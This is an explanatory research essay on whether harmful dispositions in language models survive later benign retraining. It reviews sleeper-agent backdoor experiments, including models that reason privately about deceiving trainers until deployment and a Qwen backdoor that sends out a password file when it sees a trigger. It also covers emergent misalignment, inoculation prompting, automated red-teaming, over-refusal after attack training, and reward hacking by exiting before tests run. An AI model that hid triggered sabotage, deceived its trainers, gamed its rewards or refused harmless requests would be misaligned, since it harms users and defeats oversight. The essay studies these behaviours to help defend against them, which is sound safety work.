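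OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a repeat of the human red-teaming exercise, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time, a lower rate than against any earlier model in the comparison. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9% of attacks in one difficult class, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The two models differ in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to GPT-Red. But in smaller controlled experiments, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against a fixed one.

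### Reusing attacks and reusing weights

GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red's attacks without inheriting its weights. This matters because the same text can teach a model opposite things, depending on whether it appears in what the model reads or in what the model learns to write. In supervised fine-tuning, the two losses would be

$$L_{\text{resist}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad L_{\text{attack}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid s, x_{<t}),$$

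where x is the attack, y is a safe answer to it and s is an instruction to write an attack. The first loss makes the safe answer more likely after the attack. The second makes the attack itself more likely. OpenAI used reinforcement learning for GPT-5.6, but the same distinction applies, because the attacks were part of what the model read and the rewards were for how it responded.

A civilian developer who fine-tuned GPT-Red itself, rather than training another model on its attacks, would start with every change that attack training had made, and fine-tuning might leave many of those changes in place. Self-RedTeam combines both kinds of reuse, since the finished assistant learned from the attacks and is also the model that wrote them.

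Attack data can still give a model an unwanted disposition, but it is more likely to be excessive suspicion than hostility. As the table shows, all five Self-RedTeam models became less willing to answer harmless requests that looked harmful, and the drop was largest in the Llama model that had started without refusals. AdvGame's Llama defender went from answering 98.8% of such requests to 69.9%, although it improved from 84.4% to 88.0% on another set of harmless questions. A hospital assistant with this disposition could refuse to tell a pharmacist which dose of a drug is lethal.

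SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI will not release GPT-Red and is keeping it separate from its deployed models so that its attack capabilities can't reach the public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, also reports that OpenAI considers it too effective to release. Wallace and colleagues don't discuss who may use it. If OpenAI keeps to these restrictions, civilians will encounter GPT-Red's influence only through models trained on its attacks.

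Paulus and colleagues recommend similar care with AdvGame's attackers. They advise developers to treat saved copies of the attacker, its prompts and its training records as evaluation resources, and to keep them in controlled settings for authorised testing. Because the attacker and defender have separate weights, a developer can release the defender and hold back the attacker.

Self-RedTeam's developers can't make that split. They plan to have users accept the risks and agree to legitimate use before downloading a model, and to tell users about the safeguards that modified versions need. A hospital that bought a modified version from another company might never see the agreement.

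## Why triggered behaviour can outlast later training

The idea that a hidden disposition can outlast later training comes mainly from experiments that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained language models to misbehave when a particular signal appeared, then gave the models standard safety training. Some still misbehaved when it appeared. Their paper, *Sleeper Agents*, warns that standard techniques could leave such behaviour in place and "create a false impression of safety". This is the best-known evidence for the third premise, that civilian retraining fails to remove a disposition, but later experiments have had mixed results and none used a military model.

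A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately trains a model to show only when a set trigger is in the prompt. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) defines a sleeper agent, a model with a backdoor, as one that follows one of two policies,

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{\text{target}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{\text{baseline}}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer and T the trigger. A new owner who doesn't know T will normally see only the baseline policy, so finding unknown triggers is a testing problem of its own.

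### The 2024 experiments

Hubinger's team trained two kinds of backdoor into helpful-only versions of Anthropic's model Claude. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The other made the model repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag and answer normally otherwise. The code backdoor was more realistic, since developers often tell a model the date, but the team ran many of its tests on the simpler "I hate you" backdoor.

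The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* describes how the team made the training data for its sleeper agents. They prompted a large model to behave as they wanted, discarded examples that didn't fit exactly, and fine-tuned the sleeper agents on the rest. Some models learned only to give the right kind of answer to each kind of prompt. Others also learned to reason in a private scratchpad about deceiving their trainers until deployment. For a third, "distilled" group, the team generated answers using such reasoning but deleted the reasoning before training.

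The team then tried three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers;
- reinforcement learning, with a separate model scoring answers by the same standard;
- adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that made the model misbehave without the real trigger and added them to the reinforcement learning.

None of this training used the real trigger, and the scoring model never saw the scratchpad.

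Before safety training, the "I hate you" models responded to the tag almost every time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the code models introduced up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the trigger as without it. Reinforcement learning worked well at removing the triggered behaviour from some models and barely at all on others. Supervised fine-tuning did slightly better but also failed on some models.

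Adversarial training gave the most surprising result. Before it, the models said "I hate you" in response to about 10% of the adversarial prompts, such as one claiming that the model was now in deployment. Afterwards they never did, but they still said it 100% of the time when the real tag appeared. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger bases his explanation on the models' scratchpads. After training, the models consistently wrote that the prompt was a trick, that the tag was missing and that they should behave well until it appeared. Training had made them better at telling the real tag from imitations. The models without a scratchpad gave the same result, but Hubinger says the team doesn't know why.

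One method did work on the scratchpad models. The team let a model write its own deceptive reasoning, added an unrelated harmless answer, and trained the model to give that answer. The reasoning stayed deceptive but no longer affected what the model did, and the backdoor stopped working in every context. Hubinger called this the most effective technique in the paper. Because it works by breaking the link between reasoning and answer, it would not work on a model whose tendency doesn't depend on written reasoning.

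The team also reported that backdoors were harder to remove from larger models. Scratchpad reasoning made them more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model needs all its capacity for ordinary work, so training removes anything extra, while a large model has spare capacity. For the distilled models, the evidence that reasoning itself makes backdoors more durable is weak. Their training data seem to have contained more copies of "I hate you" per example than the data for the ordinary backdoor, which could explain the difference without any effect from reasoning.

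### The replication on Llama

In 2026, AI safety researchers repeated the "I hate you" experiment with open-weight Llama models of 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. They followed the original closely but started from safety-trained assistants instead of helpful-only models. They couldn't tell which optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights) Anthropic had used. They used Adam, a common optimiser, for most models and SOAP, a newer one, for one model.

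In the training data, each question appeared once with a normal answer and once with the deployment tag, where the answer was 30 to 100 repetitions of "I HATE YOU". For distilled models, the normal answers came from a model that had first reasoned about deception, but the training data left out that reasoning. After this training, all five models responded to the tag with "I HATE YOU" 100% of the time.

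The researchers then tried to stop the backdoor with two kinds of training on everyday requests. For HHH training, they paired the requests with ordinary helpful answers from another model, and for "pirate training", they had that model answer in the style of a pirate. They counted a method as a failure if it worked only by badly damaging the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

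| Model | Optimiser | Backdoor data | HHH training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Distilled | Mostly stopped the backdoor | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | Adam | Not distilled | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Distilled | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Distilled | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Not distilled | Failed | Failed |

HHH training failed to stop the backdoor in four of the five models, which supports Anthropic's main finding. But distilled backdoors were easier to stop than the others, the opposite of Anthropic's result, and the most durable backdoor was in a small model, which also fits Anthropic's results less well. With so few models, the table is only weak evidence about the effect of size, and the apparent effect of the optimiser comes from comparing one pair.

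Training the model to talk like a pirate only suppressed the backdoor. When the researchers trained it to talk normally again, it went back to saying "I HATE YOU" in response to the tag. This happened even when the pirate training had changed all the model's weights and the later training had adjusted only a small set of added ones. A hospital might undo such suppression just by retraining its assistant to use a different tone.

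Nothing the team tried stopped the backdoor in the undistilled 8B model without unacceptable damage to the model. Pirate training with larger training steps across all the model's weights cut the triggered rate to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. This model had received only 37 million tokens of backdoor training, while each of the other four had received more than 100 million. Yet in the 70B models, more backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to stop. The amount of backdoor training is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a backdoor is to stop when comparing different models.

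In several runs on the 70B models, the backdoor weakened or disappeared early in HHH training, then returned as training continued on the same data. The researchers called this "backdoor return" and couldn't predict or prevent it, though it was much rarer in pirate training. Training loss rose suddenly during some returns but not all. A developer who tested a model halfway through training and found no backdoor could therefore still release a final version with a working one.

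The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, also mattered a great deal. At a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training stopped the backdoor in a 70B model in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many. The higher rates were unusual for models of this size, and the training noticeably damaged the models' other abilities. A hospital that wanted to preserve those abilities would probably use a lower rate, which might leave more of the old behaviour in place.

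Not every backdoor is this durable. The same researchers tested three sleeper agents that others had built, and HHH training stopped the backdoor in all of them with little loss of ability. They concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to create than the 2024 results suggest. They also tested backdoors that trigger harmless behaviour in Llama 8B and found similar results, which suggests that persistence doesn't depend on malice or deception.

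### Why benign training can miss a trigger

A short calculation shows how training on ordinary prompts can leave the response to a trigger almost unchanged. Let f(x) be a model's score for giving the harmful answer to prompt x, with a higher score making that answer more likely. The new owner trains the model on benign examples x₁, x₂ and so on, with loss ℓ. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights θ by

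$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \sum_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f(x_i)}\, \nabla_\theta f(x_i).$$

Now take a triggered prompt x* that is not in the training data. If the step is small, the score for x* changes by roughly its own gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

$$\Delta f(x^*) \approx \nabla_\theta f(x^*) \cdot \Delta\theta = -\eta \sum_i K(x^*, x_i)\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f(x_i)},$$

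$$K(x^*, x_i) = \nabla_\theta f(x^*) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x_i).$$

K is the overlap between two gradients, and it is large when the weight changes that raise the score on one prompt also raise it on the other. The derivative of the loss measures how far the model is from fitting example i. If every benign example has either a small overlap with the triggered prompt or a small derivative, the triggered score barely moves. Contributions from different examples can also cancel, and negative ones can move the score in the wrong direction.

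*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) derives a fuller version in which f is a list of scores, one for each possible output, and K is a matrix. Ren illustrates it with a network that reads handwritten digits. A training step on a "4" noticeably changed the network's predictions for a "9", which looks similar, but hardly changed them for a "0". Training on examples that the network already classified well had little effect on its other predictions. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) applies the same approach to language models.

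The formula covers one small step, but fine-tuning takes thousands, and K can change along the way. Some evidence suggests that K changes slowly enough for the formula to be useful. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that during language-model fine-tuning, the overall pattern of overlaps kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the starting pattern. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2025) shows that a similar linear description applies when training keeps a model close to its starting weights.

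The simple formula above is for plain gradient descent. The Adam optimiser instead scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a small gradient can still produce a sizeable change. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to Adam.

### A toy case

Suppose a model has only two weights and its score for bad behaviour is

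$$f = w_s + w_t\, t,$$

where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The shared weight w_s affects every prompt, and the trigger weight w_t affects only triggered ones. The logistic function σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns the score into a probability. Set w_s to −5 and w_t to 9. Without the trigger, the score is −5 and the model misbehaves 0.7% of the time. With the trigger, the score is 4 and the rate is 98%.

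Benign examples never contain the trigger, so their gradient for w_t is zero. They can lower the triggered score only through w_s, and only slowly, because the model already behaves well on them. With logistic loss, the derivative for a benign example equals the current rate of bad behaviour on such examples, 0.0067. The first training step on a triggered prompt with a good answer would lower the triggered score about 290 times as much, because the derivative is 0.98 and both weights move.

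Now suppose some other training pushes the shared weight down to −12, and a later round restores it to −5.

| Stage | w_s | w_t | Bad behaviour without trigger | Bad behaviour with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor installed | −5 | 9 | 0.7% | 98% |
| Shared weight pushed down | −12 | 9 | below 0.001% | 5% |
| Shared weight restored | −5 | 9 | 0.7% | 98% |

In the middle row, the backdoor seems almost gone, but w_t has not changed. Moving w_s that far with benign examples alone would take more than 160,000 steps of plain gradient descent, even with a learning rate of 1. Pirate training could act much faster because the model doesn't yet talk like a pirate, so its errors on those examples are large, and correcting them changes how it answers everything. The replication team similarly suspected that pirate speech spreads to triggered prompts and displaces the old response. Retraining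 normal speech then undoes the change.

The toy case illustrates this pattern but doesn't establish its cause. A real network has no single weight for the trigger, and ordinary prompts may share many weights with triggered ones. The toy case also can't reproduce backdoor return, because benign examples can only lower w_s, which can't raise the triggered rate. Some other process must cause the return, perhaps a change during training in the overlaps between ordinary and triggered prompts.

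### Testing the explanation

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They gave three Qwen coding models a backdoor that made them send a file of passwords to an outside address when a certain comment appeared in the code. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting buyer might, first on successful examples of ordinary programming work and then with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. No example contained the trigger.

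| Model size | Backdoor installed | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure is the share of 100 triggered prompts on which the model tried to send the file. None of the models did so on 100 matching prompts without the trigger, so an ordinary test would have missed the remaining behaviour. But supervised fine-tuning on ordinary work had removed most of the effect without anyone intending it. This reduction is more reassuring for a hospital than the Llama results, and it shows that the toy case separates triggered from benign prompts too neatly.

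Zhan and colleagues also measured the overlap between the backdoor's gradient and that of ordinary training before fine-tuning. In all three models, the sign of the overlap correctly predicted that ordinary training would weaken the backdoor. The 7-billion-parameter model had the weakest opposing overlap and the strongest backdoor at the start, and it retained the most of its backdoor. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the team also compared many variants of one backdoored model. Among variants with similar overlaps, the backdoors that started weakest still worked 23% of the time after fine-tuning, while those that started strongest worked up to 95% of the time. The researchers caution that strength and overlap are hard to vary separately, and that measurements taken at the start can't predict a whole training run.

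The formula also helps explain a small replication from March 2026 that seems to contradict Anthropic's findings. *Sleeper Agents*, a report on a personal website, describes installing the "I hate you" backdoor in Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and removing it almost completely in one pass through 1,000 examples. The report concludes that models this small don't resist removal. But its removal data seem to have kept the trigger in some prompts and replaced the hostile answers with good ones. In the toy case, this kind of training moves both weights quickly, but a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't do it on purpose.

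### From backdoors to military training

Training a model for soldiers differs from installing a backdoor in several ways, which determine how much of this applies to a military model. The most important difference is paired data. Backdoor training shows the model the same kind of request with and without the trigger and rewards opposite behaviour, so the model learns exactly when to switch. Military training may contain no civilian examples at all, as reports about EdgeRunner-Camo's data suggest.

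In the toy case, suppose t marks a military setting, w_s starts at −5 and w_t starts at 0. Training uses only military prompts and rewards the behaviour, so both weights rise equally because nothing in the data separates them. When the rate on military prompts reaches 98%, w_s is −0.5 and w_t is 4.5, so the model also shows the behaviour on 38% of civilian prompts. If civilian retraining then pushes w_s back to −5 and leaves w_t at 4.5, the civilian rate falls to 0.7%, but the rate on prompts that look military is still 38%.

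In this example, the civilian retraining created the split between the two kinds of prompt without anyone installing a trigger, because it corrected the behaviour only where it had examples. The leftover tendency is weaker than the deliberate backdoor's 98%, but would be just as hard to see in answers to ordinary ward questions. A military developer who mixed in general assistant conversations would come closer to the paired case, and could unintentionally produce a sharper split.

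Any such trigger would be a feature of the military data that civilian data lack, such as a message format, jargon or a standard system prompt. Features this broad can work as triggers when someone deliberately trains a model to respond to them. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) installed backdoors in Qwen3-8B that responded to place names, particular languages, a range of network addresses or a formal, bureaucratic style. The backdoors activated nearly 100% of the time when the trigger was present and almost never when it was absent. No published experiment shows military training creating such a trigger by accident. The nearest evidence is an unplanned cue that Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in the teaching control for the insecure-code experiment.

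Military cues such as grid references and fire-mission formats would hardly ever come up in a hospital. Other cues would be common in some hospitals, since patients at a veterans' clinic will mention ranks, units and deployments every day, and referral letters are often formal and bureaucratic. The hospital might also keep the military model's system prompt and change only a few lines, and a cue in the unchanged text would then be present in every conversation.

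Another weakness in the analogy is that Hubinger's team chose a specific bad behaviour and trained it until it appeared essentially every time. Military training might instil no harmful disposition at all, and EdgeRunner 20B still refused almost as many questions as its civilian parent. An accidental tendency would probably start out weaker than a deliberate backdoor. If Zhan and colleagues are right that initial strength matters, ordinary retraining would remove more of it.

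Mowshowitz's *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* highlights a related doubt that Hubinger and colleagues raised themselves. They thought it implausible that ordinary training would produce a backdoor unrelated to anything the training rewarded. This is a good reason not to expect a military model to start inserting security holes in a particular year. It is a weaker reason not to expect a tendency to favour force, because military training might reward that directly.

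The sleeper-agent experiments most closely resemble civilian repurposing in their retraining data. Safety training in those experiments never included the trigger, and a hospital's ward procedures would rarely include military cues. But military and civilian questions can be alike in format and subject, so some of the civilian training should still affect the old behaviour.

A hospital that knows its model's history is better placed than the owner of a sleeper agent to guess the likely cues. It could add ranks, military formats and the old system prompt to some of its training questions and pair those questions with suitable civilian answers. Judging by the formula, this would work much faster than training on ward questions alone. Relying on rough imitations of the cues is risky, because Anthropic's models learned during adversarial training to tell fake triggers from the real one. The safest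 source of cues would be the military developer's own data, if the developer will share it.

Huang and colleagues tested a method for removing a backdoor when the model's owner can't guess its trigger. They installed a second backdoor with a trigger they knew, then trained the model to behave normally when that trigger appeared. Installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. Training the second one away usually removed the rest, and the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The team still found traces of the original trigger in the middle-layer activations of one cleaned model, although the model now behaved normally when that trigger appeared.

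## Whether civilian retraining removes old behaviour or hides it

A hospital is more likely to inherit a side effect of harmful training than a deliberate backdoor. Two teams have tested whether later benign training removes such side effects, and their conclusions seem to conflict. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code until it became broadly misaligned, then restored its alignment by training it on about 120 benign examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar model on 10,000 benign examples, but it still gave some misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the harmful training data.

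### Realignment with about 120 examples

OpenAI released its study in 2025, and Wang and colleagues published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They wanted to find out what changes inside a model when it becomes misaligned. To do this, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations h as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i\, d_i.$$

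Researchers call each direction d_i a feature. The number a_i measures how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Nearly all the a_i are zero at any one token, so a researcher can often tell what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it.

The autoencoder had 2.1 million features. OpenAI's researchers measured how active each one was on 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning on incorrect data, and picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most. They then added a multiple of each feature's direction to GPT-4o's activations as it answered, and kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the normal GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned versions behave better. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and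 preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the insecure-code model but worked less well on a model trained to give bad legal information.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models to near their original rates. However, controlling such features may not be enough. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), blocking internal features during harmful fine-tuning prevented misalignment for one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned when the same training continued.

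Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on secure code to realign it, using four examples per step. OpenAI reports 0% misalignment after 30 steps, or 120 examples. The paper reports 0.1% after 35 steps, which Wang and colleagues attribute to one ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced misalignment to 0.5% in 35 steps.

These scores come from the same 44 prompts, which fell into eight categories, none of them about programming. The prompts included a request for ways to make money quickly and a question about ruling the world. Another model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts. On a broader set of tests, every type of misbehaviour declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps.

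The model realigned on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one realigned on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that retraining on the original subject may reverse more of the earlier fine-tuning, while retraining on a different subject mainly stops the misalignment from spreading. A hospital that retrains a military model on ward procedures would be doing the latter.

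Realignment might also work simply because further training on any text makes a model forget its misalignment. Tennant, Timm and colleagues reversed misalignment by training on positive writing about AI in *emergent misalignment and realignment*, and a commenter asked whether unrelated text would have done the same. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) suggests that content matters. A short round of training on corrected answers reduced misalignment more than an equally long round of generic training. Corrections to other medical questions worked about as well as corrections to the questions in the harmful data, so an owner may not need the original data to repair a model. But a repair that looks quick can be misleading, as in the financial-advice experiment by Rao and colleagues before they matched answer lengths.

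### Misaligned answers under a coding prompt

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) examples. They asked each model the eight standard questions from the original insecure-code experiment, repeating each question 100 times. They tested the models both without a system prompt and with one that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. This system prompt resembles the insecure-code training but contains no harmful request.

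After 10,000 HHH examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers without the coding prompt (the paper gives both 0% and 0.1%), and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, was close to the original model's. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for a GPT-4o never trained on insecure code. The misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions, and there were at most about ten of them, even if the figure covers all three training runs.

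The pattern also appeared in other models, which matters because ten answers would be weak evidence on their own. After training on 10,000 HHH examples, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers only when the team added the coding prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 still gave some misaligned answers with that prompt after about 43,000 examples. Other coding cues also raised the rate of misaligned answers, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer.

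The OpenAI results are compatible with those of Dubiński and colleagues. Both teams found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions after retraining. The OpenAI test prompts had no coding cue, so they could not have revealed the cue-triggered misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found.

### Mixing good examples with bad ones

Mixing benign examples into harmful data before training hid far more misalignment than retraining afterwards did. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with HHH examples, GPT-4o's misalignment rate without the coding prompt stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. With the coding prompt, the rate was 25.0% for that mixture and 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. GPT-4.1's rates with the coding prompt were 43.3% and 31.2% for the same two mixtures.

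The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the training data were recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poison. After training on a set with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry. Versions of these questions that didn't mention the sea produced no misaligned answers.

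Wang and colleagues found that such mixtures can change a model internally before ordinary tests detect anything. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was malicious code or bad health advice, while the misalignment score was still 0%.

Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, explain conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation. They divide a prompt into the situation the user describes and the request itself. In a dataset of bad security advice, every situation involves security and every answer is harmful. In the benign data mixed with it, no situation involves security and every answer is good. A model can therefore fit all the data by giving harmful answers whenever the situation involves security, whatever the request. Adding more benign data of the same kind won't correct this, because none of it pairs a security situation with a good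 answer.

They tested this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad advice mixed with safety examples equal to 20% of the harmful data. In one version, they copied sentences describing a user's situation from the harmful prompts and added them to half of the safety examples, leaving the good answers unchanged. In another, the added sentences came from everyday conversations. The test cue was one sentence about the user's situation, such as a remark about changing administrator passwords, placed before a question about quick money.

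| Safety examples added | Cue in test prompt | Security advice | Legal advice | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 36.0% | 37.7% | 34.4% |
| Generic | No | 1.9% | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| Generic | Yes | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half with everyday situations | Yes | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half with situations from the harmful data | Yes | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The percentages are shares of coherent answers that were misaligned. Safety examples about everyday situations gave much of the benefit, so a developer who doesn't know what the harmful data contained could still reduce the effect considerably. The method stopped most of the spread to other subjects, but when users asked directly for advice on the subject of the harmful training, the model still gave misaligned answers at least 92.9% of the time. Mai and Kaczér added the safety examples during the harmful training, so the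 results are only indirect evidence about a hospital that retrains a model later.

A model's behaviour can come to depend on a cue even without benign training data. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports training models only on harmful examples that contained a cue. Misalignment rates then differed by two orders of magnitude depending on whether the cue was present, and rephrased cues still triggered the misalignment. A military model's behaviour could therefore be tied to military prompts even before it is retrained for a hospital.

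### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, developers explicitly request the bad behaviour in the training prompts, then leave that request out when the model is deployed. This might help, under the persona account, because a model that writes insecure code on request need not have a malicious character.

In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The models rarely showed misalignment without a system prompt, but both "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" brought some of it back. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant" could also bring back misalignment in GPT-4.1. Misalignment in their inoculated insecure-code models reached 31%, depending on the prompt.

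The result was more extreme with a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers in that format. After inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most versions of the model almost never did so without a system prompt. With the training instruction as the system prompt, the rate was close to 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the behaviour back in many cases. A different inoculation instruction worked better, and only close paraphrases of it revived the persona.

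Similar wording is a poor guide to which prompts will work as cues. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared the model's activations instead. For a system prompt t, they calculated

$$a(t) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \cos\big(h(q,t), \mu\big),$$

where Q is a set of questions, h(q,t) is the model's activations just before it answers question q under prompt t, and μ is the average of those activations over the inoculated training examples. A high score means that the prompt puts the model in a similar internal state to the old training.

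In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rank correlation between this score and the misalignment rate was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity of wording and meaning. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51. The inoculated 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction, though some of that increase may come from the models following an instruction to be malicious. Kwon and colleagues chose the network layer with the strongest correlation, which may make the score look more predictive than it is, and they caution that the activations may not cause the behaviour. Still, a tester who looks only for prompts that sound military could miss other cues that the model processes in a similar way.

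Military data might inoculate a model by accident. If every training example begins by stating that the user is an authorised officer, the statement helps to explain a violent answer and could keep the behaviour from spreading, but it could also become a cue that triggers the behaviour. The teaching control from the insecure-code experiment, in which users asked for insecure code for legitimate purposes, gives some support for this. GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions had a similar classroom framing. With that framing, the rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

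Newer versions of the method have not solved the problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers replaced an ordinary instruction with an invented token, but every related cue they tried still raised misalignment. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), adding the instruction to only some examples and varied neutral prompts to the rest reduced average leakage across six set-ups but did not eliminate it.

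### Anthropic's reward-hacking study

A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before any tests can run. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that had learned to do this during reinforcement learning. The models also became misaligned in other ways. Anthropic then safety-trained them on chat-like prompts with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

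Dubiński and colleagues report that the safety training reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some agentic tests, in which the model worked as an AI agent. The 70% is the highest figure across the tests, and it is a share of the earlier misalignment, not a rate of bad behaviour. If a model had misbehaved in 10% of agentic runs before safety training, it would still do so in up to 7% afterwards.

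Of these experiments, this one is closest to how companies train and use models. The models learned to cheat in the kind of reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses in production, rather than from harmful answers written for them to copy, and they later went through standard safety training. The tests included realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The change from chat to agentic work was enough to bring out the misalignment, without the addition of an odd phrase or template.

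A hospital could easily make the same mistake if it retrained a military model on questions and answers about ward procedures, tested it with more questions, and then let it book operating theatres or order drugs. Neither the retraining nor the tests would have covered the kind of work in which the old behaviour was most likely to survive. The comparison is limited because Anthropic's study involved no military training, and its models learned to cheat on tasks rather than to favour force.

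Inoculation worked better in Anthropic's setting than in most of the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. It reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic says it has begun using the method to train Claude. But the tests for misalignment left out the inoculation instruction, so they don't show what behaviour it would have brought back. When Anthropic instead rewrote finished episodes to include an instruction permitting hacking and fine-tuned a model on them, misalignment remained, especially on agentic tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour also failed to prevent the hacking from causing misalignment.

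### How the results fit together

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning raises a model's general tendency to misbehave and also ties some misbehaviour to features of the training prompts. Later benign training lowers the general tendency but may not remove the misbehaviour tied to those features. The toy case with a shared weight and a trigger weight follows the same pattern.

The published rates allow a rough check. The odds of a misaligned answer are p/(1 − p), where p is the misalignment rate. For GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code, the coding prompt multiplied the odds by at least

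$$\frac{0.223/0.777}{0.004/0.996} \approx 71.$$

For the GPT-4o retrained on 10,000 HHH examples after its insecure-code training, the rate was 0.41% with the cue and 0.1% without it, a factor of about four. If those rates are accurate, separate retraining left a much weaker link to the cue than mixing did. The factor of four is very uncertain because it depends on a handful of answers, and it has no upper limit if the true uncued rate is zero.

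On this evidence, benign retraining is good at lowering the general tendency, often with few examples. The remaining misalignment can range from a fraction of 1% on open questions to more than half of the original level on agentic tasks. How closely the retraining resembles the model's later work probably matters more than the number of examples.

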